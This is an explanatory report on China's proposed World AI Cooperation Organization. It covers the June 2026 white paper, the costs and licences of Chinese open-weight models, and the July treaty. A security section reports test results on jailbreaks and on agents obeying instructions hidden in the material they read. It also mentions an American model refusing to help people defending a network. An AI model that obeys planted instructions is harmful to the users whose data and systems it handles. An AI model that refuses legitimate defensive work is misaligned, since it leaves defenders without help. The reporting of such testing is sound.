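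Poorer countries had less to bargain with. Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations expected little or no American interest in the G7's pledges to include developing economies in AI. The scheme under discussion was for a limited number of partners. On the last day of the talks, Wang invited every country to join China's organization.

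## 17 June 2026: what Wang Yi and Zhou Haibing said

Wang's invitation was one sentence in a press conference on global governance. The State Council Information Office, which handles publicity for China's cabinet, held the event at 10 a.m. Beijing time on 17 June to present a white paper on the subject. According to Xinhua's *国新办举行《构建更加公正合理的全球治理体系：中国的理念、倡议与行动》白皮书新闻发布会* (2026), Wang appeared with four deputy heads of government and party bodies: Jin Xin of the Communist Party's international department; Miao Deyu of the Foreign Ministry; Zhou Haibing of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency; and Zhao Fengtao of the foreign aid agency. Journalists from Chinese state media, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Hong Kong and the American channel CNBC asked questions. Wang also spoke about Ukraine, Gaza, climate policy and rules for outer space.

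### The white paper

The State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026) explains in more detail the Global Governance Initiative that Xi had launched the previous September. It covers AI in two paragraphs of the chapter on China's contributions and mentions it briefly a few times elsewhere. The two paragraphs mostly list what China had already done, from the 2023 initiative to the proposals of 2025. They include WAICO as something China "has proposed", but give no headquarters, members or date for it.

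China asks all countries to keep weapon systems under human control at all times and to prevent an arms race. Its last two action plans had left out military AI. The government also names the misuse of AI as a new security risk and wants AI governance to "guard the red line of security and ethics", but it does not define that line.

The language on trade is much harsher. The government accuses "some countries" of starting trade wars and tech wars, imposing illegal sanctions, and stretching national security to hold back other countries' technology. It complains of "small yards with high walls", an allusion to the Biden administration's description of its technology controls as a small yard with a high fence. It says a "certain major power", which can only be the United States, has left international organizations, stopped funding key bodies and paralysed dispute settlement at the World Trade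 Organization (WTO). China points to its own zero tariffs for the poorest countries and its promise not to seek new special treatment in WTO negotiations.

China wants to reform the UN and keep it at the centre. The government writes that countries should uphold the existing system "instead of reinventing the wheel", which is in tension with its plan for a new AI organization outside the UN. Its description of another new body, the International Organization for Mediation, suggests how it would reconcile the two. China calls that body a complement to courts and arbitration, and it had similarly promised that WAICO would complement the UN. China and like-minded countries began work on the mediation organization in 2022, and 33 countries signed its founding convention in Hong Kong on 30 May 2025. The convention took effect three months later, and the organization began work on 20 October. This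 timeline is the best available guide to how fast China can turn a signing ceremony into a working institution. At the press conference, Wang said the organization had already helped to resolve disputes, according to the information office's English summary, *China outlines next steps for advancing Global Governance Initiative* (China SCIO, 2026).

The Global South is the main audience. By China's figures, it produces over 60 percent of global output, adjusted for price differences, and 80 percent of global growth, yet it remains underrepresented in the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. China asks for more developing countries on the Security Council and for new shareholdings and quotas at the two financial institutions. At the press conference, Miao also asked for more UN agencies and international organizations to put their headquarters in developing countries (Lu,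 2026, *2万字白皮书重磅发布，贡献全球治理的中国方案*). China counts itself as a developing country, so an AI organization in Shanghai would fit the request.

The London think tank Chatham House thought this message would appeal well beyond China's closest partners, because developing countries have real grievances about who makes the rules. But its *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) notes that the white paper contains no major new financial commitments. The figures Zhao Fengtao gave reporters were for existing aid in all fields. They included a $4 billion development fund and more than 7,000 training courses over five years, according to Xinhua's *重磅白皮书展现改革完善全球治理的大国担当* (2026).

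### The remarks on AI

Wang set four tasks for the year: reviving open regionalism, improving governance in new fields, strengthening institutions, and building consensus. AI came under the second, for which Wang said countries had to devise new mechanisms and fill gaps in the rules. Liu (2026) quotes Wang's sentence about the organization in the original Chinese in *中国政府发布白皮书，推动人工智能全球治理*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. In close translation, Wang said that China is stepping up preparations to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization and welcomes all parties to join and promote AI for good together.

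The Chinese verb, *choujian*, means to do the preparatory work for founding something, so Wang was describing a project already under way. "All parties" is vaguer and could include companies and universities. The information office's English summary uses the phrase "a broad range of stakeholders", which fits that reading, but the members of an intergovernmental organization are states. In the published reports, Wang gives no founding date or membership terms and does not mention a treaty.

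Zhou spoke at greater length, in answer to a question about China's efforts on AI governance. Zhou mostly reviewed China's record, citing the 2023 initiative, the UN resolution, regular training for developing countries, cooperation through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and eight years of AI conferences in Shanghai. Zhou mentioned WAICO as something China had already proposed. Zhou also announced that the next conference would take place in July.

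Western reporters picked up Zhou's description of China's own conduct. In Zhao's translation for China Daily, Zhou said that China had developed an open-source ecosystem, promoted the global sharing of technology, and "firmly rejected closed and exclusive development models, as well as technological monopolies". He named no other country or company, but a listener could easily infer a contrast with the United States, which had just cut off foreign users of two models.

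Liu reports that Zhou, the NDRC official, ended with safety, saying China would control risks, strengthen prevention, and "explore" cooperation between countries on supervising AI. "Explore" commits China to very little, but this was the closest either official came to saying how governments might jointly deal with AI's dangers. Neither Quartz nor The Next Web reported it.

### How "stepping up preparations" became "called for"

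By 10:47, less than an hour after the press conference began, Xinhua had published a one-sentence report in English, *China accelerates establishment of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). "Accelerating the establishment" is a clumsier translation than Fudan University's "stepping up preparations", but readers could still tell that the work had begun earlier. Among Western outlets, the regulatory news service MLex stayed close to the official meaning in *China white paper stresses AI cooperation, trade in global governance* (2026).

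The meaning changed in two steps. Cheng's CNBC report, *China pushes for global AI cooperation organization*, kept "accelerating the establishment" but replaced the organization's name with a description, "a global AI cooperation organization". The indefinite article and lowercase letters make it sound like an idea that Wang had just put forward. Quartz, which credited CNBC with the translation, then wrote that Wang "called for the creation of" such a body, and did not mention that China had proposed it nearly eleven months earlier.

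The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) also uses "called for" directly under its headline. But the article quotes Wang as saying that China was accelerating work on the organization, and it dates Li Qiang's announcement to July 2025. A reader who stopped at the headline would have thought the organization was a new Chinese response to the G7.

Both outlets also call the NDRC official Zhao Haibing, but the Chinese reports consistently give the surname as Zhou (周海兵). The foreign aid official at the same press conference was named Zhao, so someone may have confused the two. The shared mistake suggests that both outlets relied on the same English account. Their quotation about "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development" still fairly condenses Zhou's words. The Next Web also wrongly credits Wang with Zhou's remarks on BRICS and the Shanghai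 Cooperation Organization.

### The promise of free AI

In the Chinese and English reports of the press conference, neither Wang nor Zhou offered any AI model, free or paid. The white paper does not discuss free or open-source models.

The word "free" came from reporters. The Next Web described China's efforts as focused on "cheap or free models that can be downloaded", and named DeepSeek and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Quartz also compared Chinese models with American ones, which usually require payment. This is a reasonable description of the market, and Zhou's praise for open source shows that the government approves. But companies decide whether to publish each model, and they can withhold the next one. A government promise would have to specify which models it covered, for how long, and who would pay for the computers to run them.

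A month later, in Shanghai, China made more specific offers that Zhou had not announced on 17 June. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training opportunities over five years and offered 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning tool, according to Fortune (2026). Zhou's commission and other departments issued an action plan that covers data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

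### Whether China aimed the date at the G7

The Next Web called the timing "deliberate" and said Zhou's language was "aimed directly at Washington". It cited no source for either claim, though both are consistent with the circumstances. Wang spoke on the last day of the summit, five days after the order against Anthropic and one day after Reuters confirmed the talks on trusted partners. Zhou's complaint about closed and exclusive technology fitted that news well.

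There is fairly strong evidence that the white paper was not a quick reaction to the week's news about American models. China may instead have scheduled it for the summit long before. Its Chinese text has about 20,000 characters, and two publishing houses issued it in eight languages, according to Lu. A government could hardly write, approve and translate such a document in five days. The white paper also does not mention Anthropic or access to American models.

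The press conference could not have been a response to the AI lunch in Evian, because it began in Beijing when it was 4 a.m. in France. The Next Web mentions the call by Anthropic and Google DeepMind for a US-led coalition as part of the background to Wang's remarks, but their leaders reportedly made that call at the lunch, hours after Wang had spoken. Beijing News' *直播丨国新办举行发布会，介绍关于全球治理的白皮书相关情况* (2026), a livestream notice published at 23:53 on 16 June, already listed all five officials who would appear.

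Nothing in the wording suggests that anyone added Wang's sentence about the organization or sharpened Zhou's about monopolies after 12 June, though someone could have, since spoken remarks are easier to change than a printed document. China had already opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies in its 2023 initiative, and Li had warned of an "exclusive game" in 2025. Even if Zhou was replying to the Anthropic order, Chinese officials had been making the same argument for almost three years.

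It is more plausible that China timed the white paper to coincide with the G7 summit, because governments know the summit's dates well in advance. The government also writes in the paper that global governance "cannot be dominated by a select few developed nations" and that "exclusive governing clubs" are losing their foundation. Both descriptions fit the G7, although the paper does not name it. Chatham House also thought the timing was "no coincidence", but its wider argument, that China saw an opening because the United States had become less willing to lead, would have applied equally in April or September.

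China's diplomatic calendar may also explain why the white paper came out in mid-June. On 26 May, Wang spoke to reporters in New York after a Security Council debate on strengthening the UN-centred system (UN Transcripts, *Wang Yi (China) on Upholding the purposes and principles*, 2026). At the end of that month, China presented nine directions for reform to the group of countries that support the Global Governance Initiative. The AI conference was due in July, a new forum on global governance in the autumn and the APEC summit in November.

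The treaty's timing also suggests that China would have had good reason to promote the organization in June even if the G7 had met in another month. Wang signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, 29 days after the press conference, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Governments rarely agree on a treaty text from scratch in four weeks, so negotiations were almost certainly well advanced by mid-June, although China had not yet announced a signing date.

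China also gave AI less prominence than one would expect in a planned challenge to the Evian talks. *Wang Yi calls for improved rules on global governance* (2026), a report by Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK, led with the UN. Two of the ten stories linked on Xinhua's live page for the event were about AI. Macron had telephoned Xi before the summit, and in May the United States and China had said they would work together on AI guardrails. These contacts gave Chinese officials a reason to be less confrontational, though they could equally explain why the officials criticized without naming anyone.

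Commentators had described two rival camps since the week China proposed WAICO. In July 2025, days after Trump's AI plan, George Chen of the consultancy Asia Group told CNBC that "the two camps are now being formed", in a report carried by GDN Online. A year later, Chen told Fortune that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI and its supply chains. Pax Silica dates from December 2025, five months after China proposed WAICO, so it may have led China to move faster but cannot have prompted the proposal. US announcements on AI were so frequent that almost any date China chose would have looked like a response to one.

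China most likely had the white paper ready for the summer and, whether by design or by chance, published it on a day when the G7 bolstered its argument. Neither official mentions the G7 or Anthropic in the published reports. It is not public who chose 17 June or when they chose it, and earlier drafts of the two officials' remarks are not public either.

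## The offer of free AI: what developing countries can get

A developing country can get AI from China in three ways. It can download open-weight models that companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish. It can use those models on somebody else's computers, usually for a fee. Or it can send people to courses that the Chinese government organizes. Companies control the models, and the government has firmly promised only the courses.

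### The models and their licences

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up founded in 2023, opened its Kimi K3 model to users on 16 July 2026, the day China signed the WAICO treaty in Shanghai. It published the weights on 27 July. It released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published that version's weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

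These models are close to the best American ones on some tests and well behind on others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 on its general index, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this the first time an open-weight model had come so near the top. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports large gaps on other tests. On very hard exam questions answered without tools, K3.1 Pro scored 39.4 against 65.8 for a commercial rival, and on rebuilding whole programs it scored 31.5 against 65.0.

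The licence determines what a user may do with a downloaded model. DeepSeek used the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that permits almost any use, including commercial use. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3. Its main restriction, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), is that a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 months. A ministry, hospital or university can therefore run K3 internally without paying Moonshot. A national telephone company probably cannot sell K3 to local businesses without such an agreement, because the limit applies to the whole group's revenue, however small its AI business is. The technology newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and notes that it covers almost every cloud platform that resells models.

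### What a free download costs to run

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, divided mostly among 896 sub-networks called experts. For each token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than an English word, the model uses only 16 of these experts, and about 104 billion parameters in all. This reduces the amount of calculation, but the whole model still has to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI, because the next token may need any of the other experts.

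At 4 bits per parameter, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, has 80 gigabytes, so a user would need at least 18 of them just to hold the model.

The real number is higher because only K3's experts are stored at 4 bits. According to the cloud company Runpod, other parts take 16 bits per parameter, and the average is about 4.49. The files total 1,561 gigabytes, which would need 20 cards of 80 gigabytes each. Users cannot save much by compressing the model further, because Moonshot already released it in a 4-bit format, as its model card, *Kimi K3*, states.

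Twenty cards would not work either. The software has to cut the model into equal slices, one per card, and K3's internal dimensions (96 attention heads and a width of 7,168) allow only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 slices. With 16, each slice is too big for an H100, so the user needs 32 cards. Hyperstack, another cloud company, tested this the day after the release and ran the model on four machines with eight H100s each (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). The weights took up about 57 percent of the memory, leaving the rest for users' conversations and other overheads.

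Newer chips have more memory. K3 "can barely fit" on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by vLLM, a project that makes widely used software for running models. Runpod ran K3 on such a machine, but cut the maximum length of a conversation from about a million tokens to 128,000 and allowed for 16 conversations at a time. Runpod describes this setup as suitable for evaluation and light internal use, and says Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for a production service.

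On 28 November 2026, renting an H100 cost about $2.95 an hour and a B300 about $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, eight B300s would cost $86.80 an hour, or about $760,000 for a year of continuous use. These prices change quickly. Runpod charged $71.92 an hour for the same eight chips in the summer, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in late November. K3.1 Pro needs the same hardware, since its files are the same size.

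Paying by the token is much cheaper for most users. Moonshot charges $2 for a million tokens of input to K3.1 Pro and $10 for a million tokens of output. Suppose a ministry's 1,000 employees send 20 requests a day each, and each request uses 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, including the model's reasoning. Each request costs 2.2 cents, so the ministry pays $440 a day, while renting the eight B300s would cost $2,083 a day. Renting would become cheaper only above about 95,000 requests a day. The machine would then have to produce some 2,200 tokens a second, day and night, which would be difficult for a setup meant for 16 conversations. Runpod, which sells both options, also considers paying per token better for most steady, moderate workloads.

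A small model needs much less hardware. One with 8 billion parameters takes 4 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, or 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, so it fits on one ordinary graphics card. On 3 December the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* listed a single accelerator with 192 gigabytes, far more than such a model needs, at $0.50 an hour.

| Option | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
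|---|---|---|
| K3 on 32 H100s | $94.40 | about $827,000 |
| K3 on 8 B300s | $86.80 | about $760,000 |
| K3 on 64 B300s | $694.40 | about $6.1 million |
| K3.1 Pro paid by the token, 20,000 requests a day | about $18 | about $161,000 |
| Model with 8 billion parameters on one rented accelerator | $0.50 | about $4,400 |

The small model will do much worse on difficult work, but it may be good enough for sorting letters or answering routine questions. It is the only open-weight option that many public bodies in poor countries could afford to run themselves.

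None of these figures includes engineers, and a government that wants the machines in its own country also has to buy the chips and supply the electricity. It may not be able to get the chips. EconoTimes reported in late November that Nvidia had told manufacturers to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries as Washington tightened its controls on Chinese access. Huawei's Ascend accelerators are an alternative, and SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to another program for running models, includes settings for them. A country that used them would depend on a Chinese supplier instead of an American one.

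### Paying for access

Buyers can choose between suppliers of Chinese models. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven companies were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and most charged Moonshot's own price. If one supplier raised its price or refused a customer, the customer could try another. Users of Claude Fable 5 had no such alternative in June, when Anthropic switched the model off to comply with the American order.

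The difference in price from American models is smaller than the press coverage suggests. Willison found that K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A lower price per token also may not make a task cheaper, because some models use far more tokens than others to reach an answer. Models usually break text in less common languages into more tokens than the same text in English, so a user writing in Amharic may pay more for the same sentence.

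A company can withdraw a hosted model whenever it likes. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups during the rush for K3 because it was short of computing power. TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot also planned to retire its earlier K2 series by the end of December 2026, so customers who built on K2 would have to move. DeepSeek's chatbot is free for ordinary users, but the company has no obligation to keep it free.

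### What the Chinese state provides

The most definite state offer is the 5,000 training places over five years that Xi announced in July. That is 1,000 a year, or about eight for each of 130 developing countries if shared equally. Even a few trained officials may matter in a small ministry, because they can teach others, but a programme of this size cannot supply the engineers a country needs to run large models itself.

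China would offer the places through cooperation centres linked to groups such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union and BRICS, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The paper does not say who will qualify, how long the courses will last or what they will teach, so a week of lectures for officials and a year of technical training could each count as one opportunity. Jason Slater of the UN Industrial Development Organization said the places closely fitted the agency's aims, in an interview in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China’s Proposal” Opens a New Chapter in Global AI Development and Governance* (2026).

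The training places build on the workshops China promised in its 2024 capacity-building plan. Published accounts of the 2026 conference describe new promises but do not include the number of people trained in earlier courses.

Computing power and data are further from delivery. The action plans issued in July call for wider access to computing and for data sharing, but the conference reports give no figures for chips, computing hours or datasets. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, published by the Asia Society, an American non-profit organization, includes one visitor's account of Chinese contacts who said they were willing to invest jointly in AI infrastructure in the Global South, under a name separate from the Belt and Road. China's Foreign Ministry also said in July that the country "actively provides international public goods" in AI (*Coordinator for AI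 Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The open-weight models, which the state did not make, fit that description best.

### How many people use Chinese models

The most detailed figures on use by country come from Microsoft, which sells competing AI products. Its *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had gained ground in markets where American companies were weak and was surging in popularity across Africa. Microsoft attributed this growth to DeepSeek's free chatbot, its open licence and promotion with partners such as Huawei.

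DeepSeek's largest estimated market shares were 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and about 43 percent in Russia, according to an Associated Press report carried by ClickOrlando (2026). American services are restricted or hard to get in all of these countries, so the figures are weak evidence of what people would choose if they could use either. DeepSeek also often did well where it was the default chatbot on phones made by Huawei and other Chinese companies, according to the same report, so many users may have opened it because it came with the phone.

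Microsoft starts with anonymous usage data from its own products, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Its estimates depend more on these adjustments in countries where most people go online with a phone and few use Windows, which includes much of Africa. Microsoft acknowledges that no single measure is perfect. Bright Simons of the Ghanaian think tank IMANI went further, saying there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa (*Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*). But he did think that cost pushed Africans towards open models, whether Chinese ones or Llama, from the American company Meta.

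Market shares also don't show how few people use AI. In early 2026, only 10.1 percent of working-age Nigerians and 8.7 percent of working-age Kenyans had used a generative AI product, according to Microsoft estimates reported by iAfrica. If one in five Kenyan AI users chose DeepSeek, they would make up less than 2 percent of working-age Kenyans. In the Global North, 27.5 percent of working-age people had used a generative AI product, and the gap between North and South was growing.

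Downloads are an even less reliable guide. Chatham House cites a press report that Alibaba's Qwen models had reached nearly one billion downloads. One developer can download a model many times, and automated systems constantly do, while a single download may serve a whole company. The total shows that programmers around the world work with Qwen, but not how many of them are in developing countries. Microsoft's method would probably miss a local business that runs Qwen on its own server.

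The evidence suggests that Chinese models have a real and probably growing following in developing countries, especially where American products are unavailable or expensive, but nobody has measured it well.

### Security, censorship and local languages

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, ran the best-known government test of Chinese models, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow harmful instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they were working with. The second result matters more to an ordinary user, because an AI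 office assistant that reads incoming email could carry out an attacker's instructions.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party claims as the American models did. It tested downloaded copies on its own computers, so the slant came from the weights, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. A school that runs the model on its own server would get the same answers. CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, and its choice of test questions deserves scrutiny, but anyone with the hardware can download the models and repeat the tests.

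Two weeks earlier, in the journal *Nature*, DeepSeek had rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate and comparable to that of OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and as better when R1 was combined with a separate system that screens requests. This is a reasonable reply for people who use DeepSeek's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights has to build the screening system themselves, and small organizations are the least likely to do so.

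Users can remove some of the censorship. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 in early 2025 to answer questions that the original avoided, and published the result. No customer could do this with a closed model. Retraining a model the size of K3 would be much harder and more expensive.

Moonshot had the opposite problem with K3.1 Pro, which might have been too helpful to hackers. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before the release. According to the Korean forum post, the model's score on Moonshot's own test of writing attack code fell from 90.5 to 81.0 percent, which leaves most of the ability in place.

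People who defend computer networks can benefit from models that refuse less. In July the AI platform Hugging Face suffered an attack that involved an OpenAI model. Graylin and colleagues recount that its defenders turned to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, after an American one refused to help. An attacker could have exploited the same lack of restrictions.

Several governments, including Australia, Germany and the United States, have restricted DeepSeek over security concerns, and Microsoft has banned its employees from using it. Part of the worry is that the hosted service sends users' questions to a Chinese company. Running the weights locally removes that risk, but not the model's weakness to jailbreaks or its political slant.

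Much less is known about how well Chinese models work in the languages of the countries China hopes to reach. Moonshot's model card gives K3's results on 45 tests of reasoning, programming, office work and vision, but none of them tests African or South Asian languages. Older research suggests that buyers should check before relying on any model. *IrokoBench* (Adelani et al., 2025), which predates K3, tested models in 17 African languages and found much weaker results than in English, with open models behind the best closed ones. Some African developers have responded by building small models, such as South Africa's InkubaLM.

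### Open models outside China, and the dispute over copying

Companies outside China also offer free models, and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 model, as The Next Web reported. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own programming test and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. K3.1 Pro still beat Ergo on two programming tests. Nvidia also publishes an open-weight model, Nemotron 3.5. Among Chinese companies, Alibaba has offered the most advanced version of Qwen only through its own cloud.

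The description of America as closed and China as open therefore fits the best models better than the market as a whole. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models closed, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected a Chinese company to have the strongest open model. But a country that needs a good model rather than the best one can choose among several suppliers.

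The American government argues that Chinese companies built their models partly on American work. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can cost the developer far less than developing the same abilities through its own research.

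Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique when the two governments held talks in July. The practice is common and not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, so a company that did this on a large scale probably broke its contract. Databricks, an American company that hosts Kimi models, similarly prohibits customers from using their output to train a competing system.

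Distillation's contribution is harder to establish. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the Chinese had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The question matters to developing countries because, if the official is right, better protection of American models would also slow the improvement of the free Chinese ones.

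### What would keep the models free

Moonshot publishes its weights because this has been good for business. According to Interconnected, its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, and the company switched to open ones. Open models made Moonshot known abroad. They also let other companies serve customers that Moonshot doesn't have enough computers to serve itself, and the K3 licence now allows it to ask those companies for a share of the revenue. The same business reasoning could lead it to close a later model. Moonshot expects to go public soon, and investors may ask why it gives away its most expensive product.

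DeepSeek, by contrast, is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, according to Graylin. Graylin thinks its value rests on its status as a national champion and the expectation of state support. DeepSeek intends to keep publishing its models' weights. State support could keep free models available for longer than the market would, but it would also give Beijing more influence over who may have them.

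Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering export controls on advanced AI models. Chatham House adds that agencies reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the developer of GLM, whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to close their models. Graylin could not tell whether these leaders were uninformed, the government was divided or the proposed limits were narrow. Kristy Loke, writing in the same Asia Society publication, considered a blanket ban unlikely because openness had served China well. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro in November is some evidence for Loke's view, since any controls then in force did not stop the company from publishing its best model.

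Washington could also reduce the supply. Interconnected points out that American cloud companies now need a contract with Moonshot to sell K3, and that the US government could block such contracts more easily than it could block a download. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that a download alone may count as a transfer of information, which the law exempts from some controls. If the contracts ended, customers in poor countries who use K3 through an American cloud would lose access to it. Chip limits could work more slowly. EconoTimes reported that they might delay the next GLM model until 2027 and lengthen the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

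Weights that are already public are safe from most of these risks. A university that has a copy of K3 can keep using it under the existing licence even if Moonshot closes its next model or goes out of business. But the university would have to pay for its own computers and would have no right to the next model.

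## The treaty signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026

Representatives of 29 countries signed the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. As far as published accounts of the treaty show, joining WAICO would not give a country a right to the next Chinese AI model. Wang Yi signed for China. Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers, Kazakhstan its minister for AI, Indonesia its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia an official from the president's office, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended as a guest. The next day Xi opened the World AI Conference before representatives of more than 100 countries, most of which had not signed the treaty.

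The first official accounts, including Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), gave the organization's aims, legal status and headquarters but not its operating rules. The details of the treaty's articles come from a legal analysis that Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, published in August.

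### Purposes and functions

Article 2 lists the signatories' four purposes: to promote AI that puts people first and is available to all, to expand cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory" environment, to narrow the AI divide by making technology and services easier to get, and to address AI's risks together. The word "non-discriminatory" recalls China's complaints about export controls, but the United States did not sign, so the treaty cannot oblige it to change its controls.

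Article 3 restricts the organization to civilian AI and lists six functions:

- run a platform that matches supply and demand among members
- increase cooperation on capacity building
- align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and promote interoperability
- support joint research and an open-source ecosystem
- promote global governance of AI in step with the UN's own process
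- cooperate with other international organizations

The first three are the goals that Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu announced in July 2025, in the same order. The outline of this programme changed little during a year of preparation, though the other governments may have changed the details. By contrast, China's draft on AI lost much of its sharper wording at the UN General Assembly in 2024.

On the matching platform, a health ministry could ask for a tool that reads X-rays, for example, and companies in other member countries could offer one. China has far more AI companies than any other signatory, so most of the sellers would probably be Chinese. The ministry could still get a good deal, especially if several companies competed for the contract.

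The third function has the most potential to affect countries outside the organization. Interoperability means that products from different makers can work together, as when a hospital's records system can pass data to an AI model from another company. Members could achieve it by agreeing on common formats and tests. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), an intergovernmental body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists "harmonizing technical standards" and "ensuring interoperability" among the main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). This wording is stronger than the verbs in Magliveras's account, "align", "coordinate" and "promote", which commit the organization only to trying.

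In practice, other work may come before standards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows standardization in China, lists WAICO's priorities as capacity building, the matching platform and support for the UN. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that in November China's Foreign Ministry again emphasized practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

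The open-source function is similarly mild. Members would encourage joint efforts to develop an open-source ecosystem, but no government or company would have to publish a model. Moonshot could keep its next Kimi model closed, or Beijing could restrict downloads of it, without obviously breaking the agreement.

Magliveras complains that the functions overlap with the purposes, and notes that the limit to civilian AI appears only in Article 3. The limit excludes autonomous weapons from the organization's agenda, although China had asked for human control of weapon systems in its June white paper. It does not settle the harder case of a model that is useful to both hospitals and armies, or that can both repair and attack software.

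### No duty to build or regulate AI in a particular way

The provisions that Magliveras describes do not require members to regulate AI, test models before release or prohibit dangerous uses. They also do not provide for inspections, penalties or regular reports by members on their AI laws. No such requirements or measures appear in the summaries from SESEC, RCC and the Chinese government. The main duty described in these sources is to pay the annual contribution.

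Magliveras discusses nine of the agreement's articles. There are at least seventeen, so one of the others could contain a duty to report, for example. They probably don't include a power to inspect AI laboratories or punish members, because that would be the most important provision in the treaty and a legal analysis would hardly leave it out.

An older treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, does impose duties. Countries that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report on how they have done so. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), though Magliveras writes that nobody had. No published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions human rights, though Article 2 calls for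 AI that is safe, ethical and trustworthy.

The treaty is easy to join because it imposes no duties. A government can sign up for training without rewriting its laws, and the organization cannot order it to buy Chinese equipment or adopt Chinese censorship rules. China also avoids binding duties. It is the only signatory with several companies near the frontier, so binding rules on the most capable models would have applied mainly to Chinese developers.

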